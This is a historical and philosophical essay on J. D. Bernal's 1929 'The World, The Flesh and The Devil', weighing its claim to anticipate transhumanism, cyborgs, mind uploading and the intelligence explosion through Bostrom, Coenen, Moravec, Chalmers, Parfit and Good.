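# J. D. Bernal's 1929 essay as a forerunner of transhumanism and of ideas about superintelligence

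## Bernal's essay and its place in histories of transhumanism

In his short essay *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal predicted that in the far future people would settle in space, replace most of the body with machinery, link their brains together and perhaps split into two kinds. Historians of transhumanism count the essay among the movement's early texts, and later writers have also connected it with mind uploading and the singularity. Whether it deserves this place depends partly on which ideas Bernal stated and partly on whether anyone took them from him, and there is much less evidence about his influence than about what he wrote.

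Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish-born physicist who used X-rays to study the structure of crystals, and research in his laboratories at Cambridge and at Birkbeck College, London, laid groundwork for molecular biology (Rose and Rose, *Red Scientist*, 2017). He was also one of Britain's best-known Marxist scientists and wrote *The Social Function of Science* (1939), a founding book in the study of science and society.

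Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. A cyborg is a living being with working artificial parts built into its body; the word dates from 1960. Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer, where it runs as software. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity is a point at which technological change, usually driven by superintelligence, ends human affairs as we know them. Bernal used none of these words. Calling him a forerunner means that he stated an idea earlier, whether or not later authors got it from him.

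### The plan of the essay

The title borrows the Christian list of the soul's enemies, which Bernal calls the enemies of the "rational soul" in his subtitle. For Bernal the World was inorganic nature: heat and cold, winds, rivers, matter and energy. The Flesh was living nature, and above all the human body with its diseases. The Devil was the mind's own desires, fears and stupidities. Bernal explains his method in an opening chapter, gives each enemy a chapter, and in two closing chapters puts the results together and considers how likely they are.

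Bernal thought prophets make two mistakes. They mistake what they want for what will happen, which does most harm to forecasts of the near future, and they mistake the accidents of their own society for laws of the universe, which does most harm to forecasts of the distant future. To avoid these mistakes, he adopted the principle on which Charles Lyell had founded scientific geology, that the present state of things and the forces at work in it already contain the future state. The evidence would come from history, the physical sciences and some knowledge of human desires.

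Bernal argued that a forecaster can say fairly well where a single field is heading but not how fast, and that the errors in speed accumulate because the fields keep affecting one another. He therefore let one field advance while he held the others still, did the same for each in turn, and only then combined them. He also required the developments predicted for any one date to be consistent with one another. Chemical control of life, for example, presupposes very advanced chemical apparatus. An advance in one field may also make another pointless, as an industry for synthetic food would be if blood could power animals directly. He left out discoveries that nobody had yet imagined, but conceded a considerable chance that one of them would change the whole course of development.

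The method works best on the World, where prediction is at first "almost a business of mathematics". Bernal foresaw materials designed molecule by molecule, rockets, and ships with metal sails pushed by sunlight. He then designed a permanent home in space, a hollow sphere about ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids, powered by sunlight and holding perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people. He estimated that an interior eight miles wide would offer as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above it. This is about right, since the interior would hold roughly 270 cubic miles and the countryside 210. He conceded that life in such a globe would be dull for people as they are, but answered that human interests would change, which mixed the subject of later chapters into a chapter meant to cover only the World.

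In the chapter on the Flesh, surgeons replace the body until a living brain is left in a cylinder with artificial senses and limbs, and then they connect one brain to another. Bernal was more cautious in the chapter on the Devil. He thought psychology was about as advanced as physics had been in Aristotle's time, and he tried only to estimate how far human nature might slow or stop the other changes he foresaw. He worried less about specialization and bureaucracy than about a loss of desire. If psychologists learned to satisfy people's ordinary wants, humanity might settle permanently into eating, dancing and love-making. He also expected people to feel disgust at the bodily changes, and admitted that he had felt it himself while imagining them.

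Some of Bernal's predictions about space and the body are easy to combine. A person without most of a body needs little oxygen or food, and so is better suited to space than someone with a whole one. Bernal thought the effect of losing the body on the mind was unpredictable, and would probably still be so when surgeons came to perform the operation. The result might be a wreck or a great gain in mental grasp. In the last chapter, he asks whether all of humanity would change or only a part.

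In that chapter Bernal gave the scheme, "or something like it", "about an even chance of occurring". This was bolder than most prophets of the period risked, but it is less definite than it looks. Bernal set no date, and "something like it" leaves open how much could fail to happen before he would count as wrong. The scheme also has many parts, some of which could come about without the rest. Nor did he calculate the figure. He promised to justify it by analysing causes at work in the present, then argued that societies organized round producing food will need a new purpose once they have enough of it. That may be a reason to expect some large change, but it does not justify a probability of one half for this one.

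### What Bernal thought of it in 1968

Bernal wrote a foreword for a second edition in November 1968. He still thought that the essay had "validity in its own right" and contained many of the seeds of his later work. Energy supplies had grown far beyond his predictions, and space travel by rocket had arrived. Much of the rest of the foreword lists what the essay had missed: atomic fission, nuclear fusion, the laser, the electronic computer, and the double helix of DNA, which he ranked as the greatest discovery in all modern science. His method had deliberately left out such unimagined discoveries. He mentioned the computer for its use in guidance and communications, but did not suggest that it might think.

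Bernal still considered the chapter on the Devil the most important, though he now found it too Freudian. He largely stood by his separate projections for the three fields but doubted the closing chapters, which combined them and needed "most alteration and real predictive power". He did not retract the vision. Coenen (2014), in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, notes that Bernal was still publishing ideas of this sort in 1958, in *World Without War*.

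### Haldane and the book series

*Daedalus, or Science and the Future* prompted the essay. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave it as a talk in Cambridge in February 1923 and soon turned it into a very successful short book. Haldane expected people to control their own heredity and to grow babies outside the womb, a process he called ectogenesis. Bernal names Haldane, has his future human being begin life in an "ectogenetic factory", and alludes to "the dreams of Daedalus" near the end of the essay.

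He also disagreed with Haldane about the means. He wrote that altering heredity was bound to be slow and that the possibilities of flesh and blood would eventually limit it, whereas surgery and machinery offered a more direct route. Summaries sometimes blur this difference. *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015), for example, describes Bernal's people as interfering with their own "germ plasm", the hereditary material, and eventually modifying their genetic code. That was Haldane's programme more than Bernal's. The difference matters for Bernal's standing as a forerunner because he anticipated the cyborg rather than the engineered embryo.

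Both books belonged to the To-day and To-morrow series, which ran from 1923 to 1931. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* counts 110 volumes by more than a hundred writers. Most of the volumes looked about a lifetime ahead, and a few looked much further. Max Saunders, who has studied the series, credits Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell with setting its witty and speculative tone. So Bernal was writing in an established genre with a ready audience. McCray found that the *Daily Herald* greeted his volume with the headline "NO MORE SEX!" in February 1929.

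According to Oxford University Press (2019), Winston Churchill wrote an essay in response to Haldane's *Daedalus*, Aldous Huxley drew on it for *Brave New World*, James Joyce read twelve volumes of the series, and T. S. Eliot reviewed some. This is good evidence for the reach of Haldane and of the series as a whole, but it does not show that any of the four read Bernal's volume.

### What historians credit to Bernal

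*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the history that transhumanists most often start from, mentions Bernal only twice, each time briefly. It was written by Bostrom, a philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He first lists Bernal's essay among the discussions that *Daedalus* set off, and describes it as speculation about "space colonization and bionic implants" and about mental improvements that social science and psychology would bring. He later writes that *Man into Superman* (1972), by Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), continued "the tradition started by Haldane and Bernal".

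The clause is accurate, but Bostrom leaves out the joining of brains, which produces the largest mental change in the essay. His section on artificial intelligence, the singularity, nanotechnology and uploading does not name Bernal. He traces the idea of a singularity from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958, through the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 to the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. He describes uploading as a three-step procedure (scan a brain, reconstruct its network, run the result on a computer) but does not say who first thought of it. Bostrom therefore credits Bernal with helping to begin a tradition of writing about enhanced human beings, but does not present him as a forerunner of ideas about uploading or superintelligence.

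Coenen, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives Bernal a much larger role. Coenen traces today's discussion of human enhancement to British visions of the future, and elsewhere dates the birth of transhumanism to between 1870 and 1930. In his account, the explorer and freethinker Winwood Reade supplied the blueprint in 1872, H. G. Wells developed it, and Haldane, Julian Huxley and "in particular" Bernal added technical imagination.

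Coenen holds that Bernal's essay, older essays and works from the 1930s together foreshadow almost all the core elements of present-day transhumanism. From Bernal's essay he lists links between nerves and electrical devices, mass conversion of people into cyborgs, artificial life, near-immortality for minds within a larger human-machine structure, the conquest of space, and a universe filled with intelligence from Earth. He cites Haldane and Huxley for much longer lives and control over the emotions, but Bernal predicted both. He wrote that a brain housed in its case would last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, and that feelings would "almost certainly be under conscious control".

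Coenen makes exceptions for cryonics, visions based on the digital revolution and, "arguably", nanotechnology. The nanotechnology exception is open to dispute. McCray, a historian of technology, finds it hard to read Bernal on molecular materials without thinking of the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 speech about manipulating matter on that scale, and of Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s. The digital exception is harder to dispute and more important, because uploading, as defined above, and nearly all modern thinking about superintelligence depend on computers.

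Coenen also reads the essay politically, as part of a fight by left-wing scientists against Christianity and the old social order. The timing complicates this reading a little, since Rose and Rose say that Bernal wrote the essay "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". Its politics are also mixed. It presents rationalized capitalism and Soviet planning as two ways to the same plenty, but later predicts a proletarian dictatorship.

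Other scholars compare transhumanism with religion. *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (Krueger 2005) compares the hope of living forever in computer storage with ancient Gnosticism, whose followers sought release from the material world. Coenen also compares Gnosticism with Bernal's final image of the altered human race, in which consciousness may dissolve into light. The resemblance is real, but the comparison would also fit many writers who had never heard of Bernal.

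The entry on transhumanism at Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, lists Bernal among the notable "proto-transhumanist" thinkers. It takes this from Coenen, so it should not count as an independent judgment. The entry also cites the sociologist James Hughes for the description of transhumanism as "a modern form of Enlightenment techno-utopianism". On that view, the history of transhumanism begins with Francis Bacon in the 1620s, three centuries before Bernal's essay.

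### Earlier candidates

Reade has the best claim to being first. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), he predicted that science would give people new bodies, that they would invent immortality and colonize space, and that humanity would come to think, feel and act as one. Critical Posthumanism finds most of the concepts of modern transhumanism there, more than a century before the Californian circle that launched the present movement around 1990. According to First Things' *Early Transhumanism*, Charles Rubin's *Eclipse of Man* also includes Reade in its genealogy.

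Reade wrote that science would transform the body "by means which we cannot conjecture", and that readers of his day could not have understood them even with an explanation. Bernal proposed specific means at length, down to the fluid around the brain and the kind of limb to attach. This is the strongest reason to give him his own place in histories of transhumanism. If the aspiration alone counts as transhumanism, its history should begin with Reade or earlier; Bostrom quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, in the eighteenth century, on human lifespans without any fixed limit. There is better reason to begin in the 1920s if transhumanism requires something closer to an engineering proposal.

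Wells arguably held this outlook before Bernal. In a 1902 lecture, *The Discovery of the Future*, he told the Royal Institution that "man is not final" and that what would come after man was the most fascinating question in the world. Coenen notes that both this lecture and Bernal's essay follow Reade in holding that science can predict the human future. The ambition behind Bernal's first chapter was therefore not new either, although his procedure of separating fields and recombining them is more explicit than anything Coenen quotes from Reade or Wells.

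The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, a contemporary of Reade, inspired the movement called Russian Cosmism. Critical Posthumanism notes that some writers consider him the first transhumanist. A Russian line of influence would bypass Bernal, which is a reason to doubt that transhumanism had a single founder.

Even the brain kept alive by machinery had a precedent in fiction. In Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, an extract from a 2019 book, the science writer Philip Ball points to "The Machine Man of Ardathia", which *Amazing Stories* printed two years before Bernal's essay. Its visitor from the future is a foetus-like being encased in glass and wired to machinery. Ball calls Bernal's ideas "clearly indebted" to the science fiction of the time, but he gives no evidence that Bernal had read this story, and the similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing.

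### Who read the essay

The same caution applies to Bernal's supposed heirs, but one of them, the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon, acknowledged a debt in print. In the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), he wrote that "certain ideas about artificial planets" came from Bernal's "fascinating little book". The acknowledgement covers only the space habitats, not the enormous brains in towers in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which Ball compares to Bernal's cased brains.

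The essay's influence is generally clearest in science fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* describes it as a store of models that writers used for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant" of it, and compares its joined minds with the group minds in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction. Clarke very probably knew the book. A listing at the bookseller Bookbot quotes him as calling it "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made", but does not say where he wrote this. He certainly had dealings with Bernal. In *Galactic gadgetry*, a Times Higher Education piece on Haldane, Clarke recalled that Haldane stepped in to address the British Interplanetary Society in April 1951 because Bernal had "just let us down". The invitation to Bernal does not show which of his ideas Clarke used.

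Coenen reports that Bernal was the model for the character who represents Wells's utopia in the 1936 film of *The Shape of Things to Come*, for which Wells wrote the script. Bernal had built on Wells's ideas, and if this report is right, he in turn influenced the older writer as a public figure.

The documentation of Bernal's influence does not extend to the later technologists. SF Encyclopedia connects his plan to turn stars into efficient heat engines with the Dyson sphere, the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of surrounding a star with structures that collect its energy. The two ideas clearly overlap, but this does not establish what Dyson took from the essay. Bostrom places Ettinger in a "tradition" with Haldane and Bernal, but does not say whether Ettinger had read them or merely wrote about similar ideas.

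Coenen likens Bernal's hierarchy of minds to the visions of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Bernal's universe full of intelligence to that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He doesn't quote any of them acknowledging Bernal. Bostrom traces a line from von Neumann to Good and Vinge that leaves Bernal out. Neither Coenen nor Bostrom quotes a passage in which Good, Vinge, Moravec or Kurzweil cites the essay, and on that evidence one can claim only that their ideas resemble Bernal's.

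## From a brain in a machine to an uploaded mind

Bernal could have been the first to describe mind uploading even if nobody took the idea from him. The case that he was first rests on "The Flesh", the chapter in which he imagines replacing the human body in stages. For most of the chapter the living brain survives and only its equipment changes, so he is describing a cyborg. He discusses replacing parts of the brain itself only in the last two pages, and even there the result is not software.

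### The brain in the cylinder

Bernal pointed out that people have always added things to their bodies, but that stone tools, clothes and spectacles all stay outside the living tissue. He thought the decisive step would be to build foreign parts into it. One reason he gave was that the body wastes energy. In a "civilized worker", he wrote, the limbs are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in food, while the organs wear themselves out supplying them. He gave no source for the figure. He also thought the mind needs more senses, and more ways of acting, than the body provides.

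Bernal called his story a "fable". In an age when people live to about 120, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck or wears out his cells, and must give up either his body or his life. He gives up his body, because "it is brain that counts", and a brain supplied with fresh blood can still think. Bernal wrote that experimenters had already done this with a dog, which he considered three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons attach its nerves to apparatus that exchanges electrical messages with them. Bernal described the resulting life only as "perhaps preferable to complete extinction".

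Bernal conceded that the accident might be far-fetched and suggested a slower route. Surgeons could use a person's spare nerves to add organs that detect radio waves, infrared light or X-rays, and could retrain pain nerves to signal faults in machinery. If the first patients found life tolerable, the operation might become the normal end of an ordinary life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in their original bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love, and then pass through a stage like a chrysalis, in which surgeons rebuilt them and they learned to use their new organs.

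Bernal called the result a mechanized man. The brain floats in fluid inside a short, rigid cylinder, and an artificial heart-lung-digestive system outside the cylinder supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that connects them to periscopes, telescopes, microscopes or television. The organs of smell and taste become instruments for chemical testing. Jointed limbs like those of a crustacean range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and special organs repair the others. Some senses and limbs operate far away by remote control, and different people can take turns using them, so the brains seldom need to move. The brain would still die, after perhaps a thousand years.

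Bernal's brain in a machine is a cyborg, and Bostrom's phrase "bionic implants" describes it fairly. It is not an uploaded mind, because the person is still a living brain and dies with it.

It is also unclear how much the mind would gain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS, calls Bernal's case for the mechanized man "balderdash". He argues that ordinary people could control flexible machines just as well, and that Bernal's "box-men" could hardly exceed normal psychological limits with the same brains. He thinks they would probably go mad, since the brain evolved together with the body and illness disturbs both. Bernal had anticipated the point about machines, but replied only that the unaltered body and mind must become a limit "sooner or later". The point about brains is harder to answer at this stage of the scheme, but it is weaker against the later stages, in which Bernal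 changes the brains too.

### Replacing the brain

After describing how several brains could be linked, Bernal returned to the single brain, now that of a person who already belonged to such a group. He expected scientists to make artificial life and then improve on it, using a thousand materials where nature had one. This new living material would gradually take over what he called the inferior functions of the brain, such as memory and reflexes. The brain would spread out into groups of cells, or even single cells, with complicated connections between them. It would take up a lot of space and could no longer move about, but its distant sense organs would make up for the loss of movement.

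Spreading the brain out would make every part easy to reach for repair. Bernal concluded that this would ensure "a practical eternity of existence", because even replacing an organic brain cell with "a synthetic apparatus" would not break the continuity of consciousness. Later writers use the term "gradual replacement" for exchanging the brain for artificial parts piece by piece while the person stays conscious.

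The passage describes something close to uploading, but each replacement is another physical part, so the person remains one particular object whose materials have changed. Bernal did not say that anyone would replace every cell within a single life. He wrote that the original living substance would dwindle and disappear, but he was describing the whole human line, and this could happen over many generations. But he also wrote that the new life would keep "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old", and uploading depends on the idea that a mind can outlast its material.

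### The attribution of 2008

The best-known statement that Bernal was first with the idea of uploading appears in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In an appendix on the history of uploading, also called whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom write that the idea's earliest origins "can perhaps be traced back to" Bernal's essay. Bostrom had not made this connection in his 2005 history.

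The "perhaps" is justified. Sandberg and Bostrom correctly describe Bernal's vision as a gradual replacement of biology with artificial parts. In their own account of gradual replacement, the information in the artificial system can afterwards be moved elsewhere, a step Bernal does not describe. Arthur C. Clarke could not have found this idea in Bernal's essay, but he used it in *The City and the Stars* (1956), the next work in their history. In the novel, a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and puts them into newly made bodies.

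Sandberg and Bostrom's long quotation from Bernal also contains an error that reverses his meaning. It reads "Every part would not be accessible for replacing or repairing", where the 1970 edition has "now be accessible". The sentence makes no sense with "not", since Bernal goes on to say that this accessibility would make the brain practically immortal. The mistake is older than the report. It also appears in the Marxists Internet Archive's text of Bernal's chapter, which was transcribed in May 2002 from a copy on Shalizi's website, according to the archive's contents page for the essay. They may have copied this text or one like it.

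### Moravec's operation

Sandberg and Bostrom credit the roboticist Hans Moravec with the first popular account of how an upload might technically work, in his book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) first considers redesigning people through their genes. He rejects this because the redesigned people would still be made of protein, which tolerates few environments, and neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Bernal had objected to Haldane's programme on similar grounds.

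Moravec then considers moving a human brain into a robot body, which is essentially Bernal's mechanized man. He rejects this too, because it would overcome most physical limits but leave "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". He therefore asks how to get the mind out of the brain, and answers by describing an imaginary operation on a patient who stays awake throughout.

A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses that pass between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and general knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models this layer, then runs it on a computer beside the bed. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs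 match the tissue's almost perfectly.

The patient then tests the program. While they hold down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the neurons near the layer and feed them the program's output in place of the tissue's. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue, which no longer has any effect, and moves down to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new body.

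The replacement is gradual, as in Bernal, but it produces a program, and most of the advantages Moravec describes follow from that. The patient can turn up the speed and think a thousand times faster. The program can run on several machines at once, which produces several versions of the same person. Copies kept in scattered places would make permanent death very unlikely, although a restored person would lack any experiences from after the copy was made. The mind could also travel between planets as a laser signal.

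Nobody in Bernal's essay scans a brain or writes a program, so nobody can copy a person or keep a backup. His people survive by repair, which is no help if something destroys all the parts at once. They explore distant places by borrowing sense organs there, not by travelling as data. He comes closest to describing a faster mind when he suggests that linked minds might alter their sense of time, so that they could see geological change as movement and tell apart the fastest vibrations. That would widen their range of perception, but he does not say that they would think a thousand times faster. These are large omissions, but in 1929 Bernal had no electronic computers to draw on.

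### Would consciousness continue?

Bernal and Moravec both need the person to survive the replacement, and Bernal simply asserts that consciousness would continue. A reviewer noticed the difficulty at once. *The Man of the Future*, a notice in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* in December 1929, complained that Bernal had "failed to distinguish brain from personality" and that his scientific method gave him no way to deal with the problem. To reach the survival of a person whose whole brain has become synthetic, his remark needs an argument like this:

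1. Replacing one brain cell with a synthetic device that does the same work does not interrupt consciousness.
2. This is true of every cell, even when most of the brain is already synthetic.
3. If no single replacement interrupts consciousness, the whole series does not interrupt it either.
4. If consciousness continues without interruption, the original person survives.

Bernal states only something like the first of these, and does not specify that the device must do the same work as the cell.

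The philosopher John Searle is the usual source for the objection that consciousness would not last. Sandberg and Bostrom cite him for the view that replacement would gradually remove conscious experience. His best-known argument concerns computers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, he holds that a computer only manipulates symbols by rules, without understanding them, and can at best simulate the biological processes that produce minds.

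This objection is a bigger problem for Moravec than for Bernal. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible, but denied that running a program could be enough for thought. Moravec's patient ends up as a program, whereas Bernal's brain becomes a network of artificial cells, many of them alive, which might do whatever real cells do to produce experience. Searle's argument leaves that possibility open.

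The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most developed reply in defense of gradual replacement, first in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and again in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers supposes that each new part exactly reproduces the inputs and outputs of the part it replaces, so the person behaves just as before and still says that nothing has changed. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade away or remain.

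If consciousness vanishes when surgeons replace one particular part of the brain, they could divide that part into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them, in which case the surgeons could divide again. If it kept vanishing suddenly, a person's whole experience would eventually have to depend on a single neuron or less, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it fades, some people would see in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that they see in colour. They would be conscious and reasoning normally, yet badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness most probably remains.

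His argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and he acknowledges that this would fail if neurons work in ways no computer can calculate. It also depends on how far we can trust what the altered person believes and says. According to a summary at downes.ca, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem": people who doubt that silicon can be conscious have no reason to trust the testimony of someone whose brain is turning into silicon. Moravec's button has the same weakness, because if the program sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference whether or not any experience has been lost. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers Chalmers's argument the strongest for the view that consciousness does not depend on a particular material, but offers a way to reject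 the argument without supposing that experience fades.

Even if consciousness continues, the person at the end might be someone else. Here Sandberg and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's Physical Spectrum, a thought experiment they describe as a series of cases running between two different people. They appear to have confused two of his examples. Parfit (1987) describes the Physical Spectrum as a range of cases in which a future person has some proportion of the cells in Parfit's brain. This example supports Bernal. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the person's psychology continues throughout, and use it to suggest that someone could survive the replacement of the whole brain.

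Parfit's Combined Spectrum is the example that causes trouble for him. In it, body and mind change together, one per cent at a time, until the result is Greta Garbo. Each step looks too small to matter, but Parfit says, in a passage the notes quote, that at the end "the resulting person would not be me". Small steps can therefore add up to a different person. Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum* adds that in the middle of the series there may be no answer to who the person is.

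Which spectrum fits Bernal's proposal depends on whether the mind changes along with the brain. Replacing brain cells while keeping the mind the same belongs to the Physical Spectrum. But Bernal also expected the people he imagined to acquire new senses, control their feelings at will and share memories with others. After a thousand years of this, the mind might have changed as completely as the brain, and continuity of consciousness would not settle whether the original person had survived.

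Chalmers believes that a person would survive gradual replacement, and defends a chain of steps very close to the one above. He imagines a man called Dave who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month for a hundred months. One could object that Dave survives only to a degree and slowly dies. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing all of us. This reply is good when the mind stays the same, as Dave's does, but weaker when the mind changes too. Chalmers nevertheless thinks a person could also survive gradual enhancement if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before.

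Moravec uses the same fact about matter to make an argument that Bernal's sentence lacks. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, quotes him as holding that a person is a pattern and a process, not the machinery that supports them: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." Moravec's evidence is that by midlife the body has replaced all the atoms it had at birth.

In *Who am I + What am I*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2023) starts from the same fact but reaches a much less confident conclusion. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, and imagines that someone copies this pattern while he is asleep. He would still be there, so the copy would not be him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he infers that "gradual replacement also means the end of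 me". Yet natural processes are already replacing him all the time. He leaves this as a dilemma, whereas Bernal saw no difficulty.

The weak point in Kurzweil's reasoning is the claim that two processes with the same result must be equivalent. Chalmers points out that a person's identity may depend on the stages in between. He is unsure whether anyone would survive an instant scan that destroyed the brain, partly because a scan that left the brain intact would produce two people with a claim to be the original. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, which he considers the safest method. Bernal's version avoids the problem of two claimants, one of the main objections to uploading, because it never makes a copy. The absence of copying technology also makes him a doubtful forerunner of uploading.

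Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that gradual replacement, the route Bernal imagined, would be technically very complex, since the equipment would have to scan a living brain and connect with it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre while it kept working and changing. They did not expect this route to come first, because anyone with that technology could also scan a brain by taking it apart.

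## Accelerating change, joined minds and superintelligence

A mind need not be software to be superintelligent, so Bernal could have anticipated superintelligence, or the singularity, without anticipating uploading. Whether he anticipated the singularity depends on what the word means. People use it for accelerating technological change, for a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence, and for a break in history beyond which human life as we know it does not continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools along roughly these lines in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats the self-reinforcing rise in intelligence as the core meaning. Bernal held one of these ideas without the others.

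### Faster change

Bernal believed that change was speeding up. He complained that even the more enlightened prophets stopped at "some static Utopia", despite all the evidence of "ever increasing acceleration of change". In the chapter on the Devil, he added that the changes he foresaw would probably come more and more often, as past changes had.

Bernal suggested that new machinery gives power to the people who introduce it, whom he called the mechanists, and that so far they had always defeated their opponents. But he thought faster change was also harder for ordinary minds to adapt to and provoked more violent hostility. If that hostility grew faster than the mechanists' power, it could reverse the whole process, and he thought this might happen sooner than people supposed.

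Almost thirty years later, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of them used the word "singularity", though Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attributes it to von Neumann. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, but it adds to Bernal the suggestion that acceleration leads to a particular point. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science, which is close to Bernal's fear about the loss of desire.

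Kurzweil based a forecast on accelerating change. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially, and Bostrom credits Kurzweil with documenting similar growth in several other technologies. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. Bernal had already rejected this kind of forecast because he held that nobody can predict how fast a field will develop.

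Exponential growth alone does not produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, but it never becomes infinite, and no point on the curve differs in kind from any other. A singularity requires the doubling time to shrink, and for that, progress must speed up further progress.

### Good's loop

I. J. Good described how this might happen. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine". The better-known version came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one step that Chalmers makes explicit, the argument runs:

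1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each one after it, so intelligence would rise explosively and leave people far behind.

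Good called this an intelligence explosion. The earlier steps don't fully support that conclusion, because they show at most that each machine could build a better one, not how much better. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, even an endless series of improvements would add up to only twice the first. Chalmers also acknowledges that disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

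Chalmers distinguishes this from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster without necessarily getting cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and computers now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time for all the doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years. Physical limits would intervene before the speed became infinite, but here the doubling time does shrink.

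Parts of Bernal's essay resemble Good's loop. Bernal expected surgically altered people to take control of the medical profession and direct the mechanisms that would carry out the operations. Altered people would therefore be in charge of improving the surgery that had altered them. He wanted to improve the brain too, because he thought modern life called for "a better organized cerebral mechanism", and he imagined machinery organized "not for production but for discovery". If altered surgeons were cleverer than ordinary ones, and used their extra intelligence to make still cleverer surgeons, the result would be an intelligence explosion among people who were part machine.

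But Bernal does not say that they would. He does not explain why the altered surgeons rise to power, and they mainly give their patients new senses and limbs. Any gain in mental grasp would be an unpredictable side effect of the operation and would not cause the next advance.

Bernal's treatment of another problem is better evidence that he did not have Good's idea. He feared that as scientists went deeper into nature, there might be too few minds able to understand it. Anyone who had thought of the loop would have had an obvious answer, that improved minds could make better ones. Bernal instead answered that nature had usually turned out simpler than it looked, and that better theories and symbols would reduce the difficulty. Elsewhere he relied on wider education to find the able minds that already existed. He attributed progress to desire, writing that in getting what we want "we become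 different", and then "we desire something new".

Even if one reads a feedback loop into Bernal's surgery, the loop would be slow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback in AI development into loops for software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, where the main delay is training a new model, and chip production last, because it requires building factories. Bernal's people have the operation only after a long ordinary life. Those who had already had it could add new organs sooner, but a loop that depended on new patients might take a century per cycle.

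Chalmers singles out John Campbell's science fiction story "The Last Evolution", published in 1932, three years after Bernal's essay, as an early version of the intelligence explosion.

### Moravec's estimate

Bernal gave no dates, but several later writers based theirs on the growing power of computers. Moravec began with the retina, which he considered the best understood major part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each fibre delivers about ten results a second. A computer program needs at least 100 instructions to calculate one result. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, roughly the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

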